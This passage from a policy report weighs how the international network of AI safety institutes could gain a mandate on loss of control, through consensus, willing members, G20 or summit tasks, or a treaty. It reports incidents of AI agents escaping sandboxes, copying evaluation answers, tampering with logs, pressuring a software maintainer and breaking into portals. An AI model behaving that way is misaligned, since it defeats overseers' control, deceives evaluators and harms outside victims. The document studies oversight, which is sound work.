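*Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026) relayed Henna Virkkunen's view that the AI Act is enough. If the rest of the European Commission agrees with her, it has little reason to spend effort on a weaker international arrangement. But the Code of Practice already lists loss of control, so the AI Office could accept a mandate that names this risk without changing anything at home. It would probably be more cautious about a text on sharing incident information, because companies might present that as a substitute for their duties under the Act.

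Besides signing the Paris Declaration, Canada was one of 20 countries that in September asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when systems reach certain capabilities. Prime Minister Mark Carney has also spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board, according to Karadeglija. When asked whether Canada was taking a leading role in these efforts, its AI minister instead pointed to domestic legislation and funding for Yoshua Bengio's research. Carney also wants the United States and China to work with Canada and France on regulation (Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*), and China is outside the Network. Canada would probably support a mandate, but might see it as second best.

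Japan's position seems closest to what the Network does now. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported more exchange between countries on assessing risks and mentioned the Japanese institute's expertise. She also stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, so Japan would probably agree more easily to joint assessments than to common rules.

Australia did not sign in Paris, although an AI agent had broken into one of its government portals that summer. Its institute has an agreement with the British institute on AI security risks, which DSIT, the British technology department, announced as an addition to its work through the Network. A search found no public position from Kenya, Korea or Singapore. The Korean institute named loss of control at its launch, so it has little reason to object. Kenya's and Singapore's silence is not enough reason to count them as supporters.

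### Four routes to a mandate

| Route | Who would have to approve | Strongest mandate it could carry | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of all ten | The institutes' heads and their ministries, in practice including the White House | Naming, perhaps with a joint assessment | Members weaken the text until everyone can accept it |
| A group of willing members | Ministers of the countries taking part | Coordinating, within the group | American developers or their government withhold information |
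| A task from the G20 or the Geneva summit | All G20 members, or the governments that sign in Geneva | Coordinating, with reports to leaders | Leaders agree on principles and give nobody the work |
| A treaty | Governments and, in many countries, parliaments | Binding | Countries with leading developers do not ratify it |

#### Consensus of all ten

The Network has no voting rule, so a change to its areas of work would probably need at least the silent consent of every member. Most directors would check with their ministries first. The American director would almost certainly have to check with the White House, given how closely political advisers now follow the institute.

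The members could make agreement easier by borrowing the phrase "model control" from Trump's task force. A text on "failures of model control" would cover much of the same ground as one on loss of control, and an American official could defend it at home. But "model control" has no agreed definition, so each member could again decide for itself what counts.

It seems unlikely that all ten members would accept a duty to send incident notices within three days. The American member might lack authority to discuss reports that companies send to the task force, and the AI Office has its own secrecy rules. A yearly joint assessment looks more feasible, because members can write one from material they are already free to share. But under consensus any member can insist on adding "as appropriate", and a few such phrases would turn the duty back into a plan.

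This route still takes the least effort. Even if it only added "loss of control" to the list of research topics, it would have taken just a few meetings.

#### A group of willing members

Members that want more could go ahead without the rest. The four that signed in Paris are the natural core. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said the UK would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The Network has already done important work without all its members, including its third testing exercise, which the United States did not join.

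The ministers of the participating countries could sign a memorandum of understanding containing most of the illustrative coordinating mandate. They would have to change the decision rule, which requires seven members to classify an incident, because the group would have only six members even if Australia and the EU joined the four. A threshold of three out of four members, or four out of six, would serve the same purpose.

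The group would be most dependable when its own institutes or companies were involved. It would have covered the UK institute's incident of July 2026 completely, because the British knew the facts and no foreign government controlled that information. The group would also have some developers within reach, since Google DeepMind is in London, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada.

The Network would depend on the goodwill of OpenAI and Anthropic to learn about their control incidents. Both companies signed the Paris Declaration, and citing their signatures would strengthen the Network's requests. But in September Anthropic held back a model from the UK institute when Washington asked it to, and the same could happen to incident reports.

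The group would also have to decide whether to admit governments that don't have their own seat in the Network. Germany signed the Seoul statement in 2024 and joined Canada's appeal at the UN, while Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed in Paris. Admitting these four would bring money and political weight, but the group would gradually become a separate body, and the Network would still have no mandate. Keeping to existing members would avoid this but would turn away governments that want to help.

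#### A task from the G20 or the Geneva summit

Leaders could also give the Network its task from outside. Burnham has a model for this in mind. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that in his UN speech in September he recalled how the G20 set up small working groups during the 2008 financial crisis to agree on principles that each country then applied. The G20 gave the Financial Stability Board its broader mandate soon afterwards.

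The comparison is only partly encouraging, because in 2009 the American government wanted common rules. As the G20's president in 2026, it has cut 16 working groups to four tracks and centred the agenda on deregulation, energy and technology, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The leaders meet at one of Trump's resorts in Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026)), and they are unlikely to give anyone a mandate for loss of control there. The UK's summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act.

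The G20's record on AI also consists mostly of principles. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry where they dealt with governing AI. He takes this as evidence that cooperation can survive in the G20 while it fails elsewhere. It is some evidence, but diplomats can keep a friendly tone for years when their governments don't have to act. The best-known product of that period, the 2019 AI principles, is non-binding and came largely from the OECD.

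China would have to agree as well. Burnham wants the UK to mediate between the Americans and the Chinese, and he has conceded that a framework acceptable to both will be difficult, as ПРАЙМ's *Economist назвал главную тему саммита G20* (2026) relayed from *The Economist*. China, India and Brazil belong to the G20 but not to the Network, so their leaders would be asked to hand a task to a group in which they have no seat. They could reasonably demand to join first, and the United States might then object to sharing test methods with China.

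The American request not to create new bodies could help the Network. If the leaders in Manchester wanted someone to follow up their compact, Washington would find it easier to accept a forum in which the United States already sits than a new institution. The compact would have to name the Network, though, because asking "relevant bodies" to continue their work would change nothing.

The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley, due in Geneva in June 2027, comes five months earlier and needs less agreement, because governments that dislike a summit text can decline to sign it. The Network grew out of such a text, the Seoul Statement of Intent, which leaders signed and the institutes then put into practice. Leaders in Geneva could likewise ask the Network for a first assessment of loss of control by a fixed date, but the summit could not require a member that had not signed to take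 part.

#### A treaty

A binding mandate would require a treaty or national laws. The 20 countries that appealed at the UN had something like this in mind, since an institution needs a right of access to verify what developers do, but they asked states only to explore the idea. In Paris, governments similarly cited the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" among earlier efforts without proposing a treaty of their own.

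A treaty would take years, and the United States could join only with the Senate's consent. If the other members concluded one without the United States, it would bind governments that supervise few of the strongest models. It could still oblige them to report what their own institutes and companies do, though that does not require a treaty. It could also oblige them to demand information from American developers that sell in their markets, which the EU already does in part.

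*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing have become unacceptable. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. After AI agents attacked companies and government websites, Australia announced a regulator, Washington demanded incident reports and several leaders signed a text in Paris that names loss of control. None of them started to negotiate a treaty. The incidents did little lasting damage, so governments may not start negotiating one until something much worse happens.

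If so, it matters which plans are ready when it happens. Governments under pressure tend to adopt whatever plan is available, as the G20 did with the Financial Stability Forum's proposals in 2008. Members that had spent two years grading incidents and publishing assessments could give negotiators tested definitions and a record of which requests developers refuse. Even someone who thinks only a treaty will be enough therefore has a reason to begin with one of the weaker routes.

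### Would the United States leave?

The obvious objection to all but the mildest mandate is that it might lead the United States to leave the Network. Most of the companies that build the strongest models are American, and a network that measures advanced AI would be much less useful without the US government. A search found no American threat to leave, so this is a guess based on the administration's rejection of other joint efforts on AI.

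If the United States left the Network, it would also lose a means it uses to spread its own testing methods. The first joint guide, for example, builds on an American draft. The British institute and the EU's AI Office would then have the most influence over how foreign governments test American models. An administration that wants to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules should find that unattractive.

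The other members might lose less from an American departure than the objection assumes. Britain has access to unreleased models through agreements with companies, and only as long as the White House tolerates it. Washington suspended that access while both countries were in the Network and restored it after a British minister lobbied for it. American membership had no visible influence on either decision. A member that left because "loss of control" was added to a list of research topics would also have been unlikely to share reports of escaped agents if it had stayed.

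A stronger version of the objection is that the United States could show its displeasure without leaving, by asking American companies to stop sending models to the UK institute again. The British would lose their most valuable contribution to any joint work on loss of control, and the other members would lose the benefit of it. British ministers have only just regained that access, so they may be more cautious about a mandate than Burnham's speeches suggest. Their caution would matter because they run the Network's business.

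This is a good reason to begin with duties that require nothing of American companies, such as a yearly assessment based on public material and notices about incidents in the institutes' own tests. The members could also let any government declare which duties it will not take on, as competition authorities do. The United States could then accept the assessment and stay out of the notices. That would leave a large gap, since all three of the summer's incidents involved American models, but the other members would know exactly what was missing.

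American policy has also changed quickly. In the six weeks after the request to withhold models became public, the administration dropped it, told its own developers to report incidents and sent its Treasury secretary to the talks in Paris. The administration could reverse course just as quickly, so rather than wait for an American position that will hold until Manchester, the willing members would do better to write a text that works without the United States but lets it join later.

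## Whether the Network is the right body

Even if the willing members agreed on a good text, the Network could still be the wrong body for the job. Many of those who called for international action on AI in the autumn of 2026, including leaders of several Network members, wanted a new institution.

### The case for the Network

The Network already exists, and its members employ people who can test AI agents and interpret the transcripts. The members have also spent two years finding out why their results differ. A new body would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists, probably by hiring them away from the institutes.

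Some members can test models before release, and a new body would start without that access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the UK institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most powerful models. Even its access is uncertain. When Bloomberg asked the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, how long the access restored in October would last, he answered that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

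Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together. Her *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) called the Network one of the most tangible results of the AI summits and proposed linking it to the UN's scientific panel on AI. She was writing about measurement in general, but the link would suit loss of control well. The institutes can run tests that the panel cannot, and they would gain the broad backing the Network lacks, since all 193 UN member states established the panel. When the panel published its brief on loss of human control, WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had encouraged AI safety institutes to engage with the panel.

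### China's absence

China took part in the Bletchley summit but has never belonged to the Network. In their paper for Chatham House, a British think tank, Wilkinson and colleagues say China and the United States are far ahead of every other country in AI development. They cite a forecast of $98 billion for Chinese AI investment in 2025 and a figure of $110 billion for private investment in the US. The figures measure different things, but they leave little doubt that without China the Network is missing a large part of frontier development.

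Chinese models have also misbehaved in tests. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a sandbox that used the UK institute's testing framework, then copied the answers to its evaluation from GitHub.

The Network's members can test any released Chinese model, but they cannot see unreleased models or incidents inside Chinese laboratories. If an agent escaped from a company in Beijing, they would probably learn about it from a victim or the press.

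#### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have begun to set up their own link. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day in almost the same words; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi said during the visit that AI development should always remain under human control.

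According to InfoCom's report on the summit, the two governments announced the channel without saying when it would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information they would share.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about the threshold for reporting an incident to the other country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Washington would have to tell Beijing under Triolo's threshold, but not under Chan's, if an American agent did to a Chinese government portal what OpenAI's agent did to the Medicare portal.

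Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Technical staff would then have to handle the messages, and he suggested they could work in existing safety institutes. The American member of the Network might therefore run one end of the channel.

The channel would reach China, the country the Network most needs to hear from, but it would connect only two governments. If China warned the United States about an agent running on servers in Korea, the Korean institute would find out only if the Americans passed the warning on. The channel also doesn't include any joint testing. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. If he is right, China is unlikely to join the Network soon, and the channel is a useful addition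 to the Network rather than a substitute for it.

A new institution would have the same difficulty including China. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrain its own industry by treaty. China's absence is therefore a weak argument for preferring another body, but it limits what the Network could claim. An assessment of loss of control would have to state that, among Chinese models, it covered only those already released. The Network's members could publish their scale for grading incidents, which Chinese and American officials could then use in their own channel without China having to join the Network.

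### Technical neutrality

Ten governments with very different AI policies can cooperate on testing partly because agreeing on a statistical method does not commit any of them to a policy. Loss of control is more contentious. If the Network published a yearly assessment of that risk, people who think the danger is exaggerated might distrust the Network's other results. Developers that let institutes test their models because the institutes only measure things might become more guarded.

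Some proposals would take the institutes much further from measurement. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants governments to turn them into independent national regulators that can enforce safety standards. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend giving them formal mandates for responding to a crisis, "not just advisory or risk-monitoring roles". Either change would remove one of the reasons developers cooperate with the institutes.

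However, an institute can work neutrally on contested subjects. National statistics offices publish figures on unemployment and crime, which political parties fight over. They protect their reputation by fixing their definitions and publication dates in advance, so that no minister can choose them to suit the government. The Network could do the same with a count of AI agents' attempts to evade monitoring. It could also publish the count separately from any forecast, so that readers who reject the forecast could still use the count.

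Avoiding the subject would also look biased to people who consider loss of control the gravest danger from AI, because they would see the silence as a favour to developers.

This reply works for a duty to measure and classify, but not for enforcement. LBC reports that the British prime minister wants his country to be an "honest broker" on AI, and the UK institute could hardly support that role if it fined American companies. The coordinating mandate avoids this problem by leaving all decisions about companies to governments and regulators.

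### Institutes that judge their own tests

An institute that tests dangerous capabilities will cause some of the incidents it is supposed to classify, as the UK institute did in July 2026. It would be tempted to give its own incidents a low grade, or to blame a faulty prompt for what an agent did. Even when someone else runs the test, as may have happened with Kimi K3, a Network member may have built the tools that failed.

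The members could partly address this with a conflict-of-interest rule. The institute that ran the test would hand over its transcripts, which at least two other members would read, and would take no part in the classification. Nine members would remain, enough to reach the seven votes required by the illustrative mandate.

Under the rule, a small group of institutes would still be reviewing one another's tests. Only a few have the staff to read such transcripts, and each knows that its own test could be next, so they might be lenient in the hope of lenient treatment later. At least one reviewer should therefore come from outside the Network. The UK institute planned an outside review of this kind, by METR, after its own incident.

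A body that ran no tests would avoid this conflict, but it would take time to create. Until then, review by nine other governments would be better than the current arrangement, in which developers mostly judge their own incidents and have much more money at stake.

### Engineering failures or loss of control

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and the founder of AMI Labs, thinks people are misdescribing the incidents. He considers them "totally preventable", as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

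LeCun repeated his view in Seoul on 12 October, saying that AI taking over the world is science fiction because current systems are not clever enough to control humanity and progress comes gradually in many fields. He thought that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

Several incidents support him. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models broke into real companies after a testing partner mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet. In August, Meta confirmed a similar breach, which InfoCom attributes to a similar error. Competent network engineers could have prevented all of these breaches.

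LeCun did not sign the open letter of 13 October calling for an international body, but the scientists who did partly agree with him. According to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they called the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Unlike LeCun, they also see a problem in the models' behaviour, which developers cannot yet predict well enough to know what an agent may safely do.

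His claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked is harder to defend. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to tamper with logs, or told the agents in the British test to invent people to pressure a software maintainer. A better sandbox would probably not have prevented the Medicare breach, since that agent was researching medical spending and presumably needed the open internet.

If LeCun is right about the cause, the Network may have the wrong experts, because cybersecurity agencies know more about containment than AI evaluators do. In that case, a yearly forecast of AI escaping human control would also waste time. But somebody would still have to collect reports of the failures, as LeCun's own comparison with aircraft suggests. Finlay credits the safety of flying partly to the governments that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944 and replaced a patchwork of national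 rules with one framework.

The members could write a mandate to record what each agent did, how the containment failed and how long the operators took to regain control. Cybersecurity agencies could help classify the cases. The record would be useful whoever is right, and after a few years it would also provide a test of LeCun's view. He would have been largely right if incidents nearly stopped once developers had repaired their sandboxes. If agents with legitimate internet access kept attacking outsiders, better sandboxes would not be enough.

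### The proposals for a new body

The main alternative to the Network would be a new international institution. Governments and scientists separately proposed rather different versions of one in the autumn of 2026.

#### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at the UN on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed it at the launch. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

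The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN member states to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, so the comparison implies powers of inspection. But the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted.

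Five of the Network's members signed the Call at its launch: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, Kenya and Singapore. Of these, only Canada also signed the Paris Declaration in November. Eight of the Network's ten members signed at least one of the two texts, while Korea and the United States signed neither. The Call does not contain the words "loss of control", but the leaders of Kenya and Singapore supported its demand for human control.

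#### The open letter of 13 October

The scientists' letter has a narrower subject, AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported 463 signatories from 34 countries, and InfoCom reported 499 signatures by 19 October. One signatory, David Lie of the University of Toronto, said the drafters had consulted both AI and security researchers (BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

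The signatories want organisations that develop, deploy or test such models to start by cutting them off from the internet (air gapping). An international body would then standardise safer ways of giving models outside access. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would record and track them, and the failures would eventually become public.

This register would arguably have missed the British incident, because agents that have permission to use the internet break no containment.

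| Task | Body in the Call | Body in the letter | What the Network could do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | For frontier AI in general | For alignment and containment | Draft them, but not impose them |
| Verification | Yes | Not among its listed tasks | Test models where developers or the law allow it |
| Meetings of states | When models cross capability thresholds | Not among its listed tasks | Convene its own ten members |
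| Incident records | The Call asks governments to share reports | Compulsory reports, eventually public | Keep a register of members' own and volunteered cases |
| Air gapping | Not mentioned | The initial default | Adopt it at once in members' own tests |

The members could start on the last row without asking any company or foreign government. They would learn less from their tests, because testing an agent without internet access doesn't show how it would use that access. This would give them a practical reason to work out when they can safely run a test online, which is the standard the scientists want the new body to write.

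The Network could not do the verification that Støre's comparison implies, and neither group of signatories settled how a new body would do it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has floated a "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models. BetaKit's account of the idea does not explain how the board would enforce its decisions.

### Would an interim mandate delay a stronger body?

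A government that opposed a new institution could use a mandate for the Network as an excuse, arguing that ten governments already classify incidents and publish assessments, so another body would only duplicate the work. The United States, which has asked the G20 not to create new oversight bodies, might use this argument. Temporary arrangements also tend to last, as the Financial Action Task Force has.

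A new institution, however, will probably take years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA came into being in July 1957. If an AI agency took as long from the date of the Call, it would open in the spring of 2030. The Network could have definitions and a severity scale ready for it by then.

The leaders who signed the Call seem to have expected something like this, since they asked UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" while exploring a new one. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that also combines the two approaches. They want middle powers to pool money for safety institutes, share testing facilities and set up common incident reporting. They would also require testing and audits for access to those countries' combined markets, which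 would pressure companies in a way that neither the Network nor a UN body could by itself.

An interim mandate therefore seems more likely to help than to delay the creation of a stronger institution, provided the members put in writing that it is interim. They could add a clause promising to hand over their definitions and records to any body with wider membership that their governments create for the purpose. They could also list in each yearly assessment the tasks that need powers they lack. A government determined to block a stronger institution would still find a reason, but it could not claim that the Network had made such an institution unnecessary.

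### Drafting before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better proposals will persuade governments to act. They argue that a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens opponents' power to block them. Their examples include the Chernobyl disaster, which led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis that produced the Financial Stability Board. They expect rule-making in response to a crisis to work best when governments can rely on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring, which is a reason to prepare the Network before one occurs.

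They also recommend "off-the-shelf" treaty texts made of separate modules that governments can adopt quickly. The Network's members could draft their mandate the same way, putting the definitions, severity scale and incident notice form in separate annexes. Negotiators short of time could then copy the definitions into a treaty without adopting the Network's voting rules, which were never meant for 190 countries.

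One module should cover how to work out who or what caused an incident. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against misattribution, and in VOA's report Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The two may look identical to the victim. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese power station on its own, officials in Beijing would need credible evidence within hours that nobody had ordered it. Evaluators who had practised reading such agents' logs could help provide that evidence if the developer released the logs.

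The idea that a crisis will create a strong international body has less historical support. After the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, governments mainly strengthened their national cyber authorities, and Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. A serious AI incident could likewise produce stronger national regulators with different definitions. The Network would then be most useful for keeping their rules and reports compatible.

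The argument also fits loss of control less well than it fits a banking crisis. Governments can learn from a disaster only if they recover from it, and the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control includes events from which recovery is impossible. A mandate that took effect only after a major incident could come too late, so the members should first bring into force the duties to record and share precursors, and leave the treaty modules until governments are ready to negotiate a treaty.
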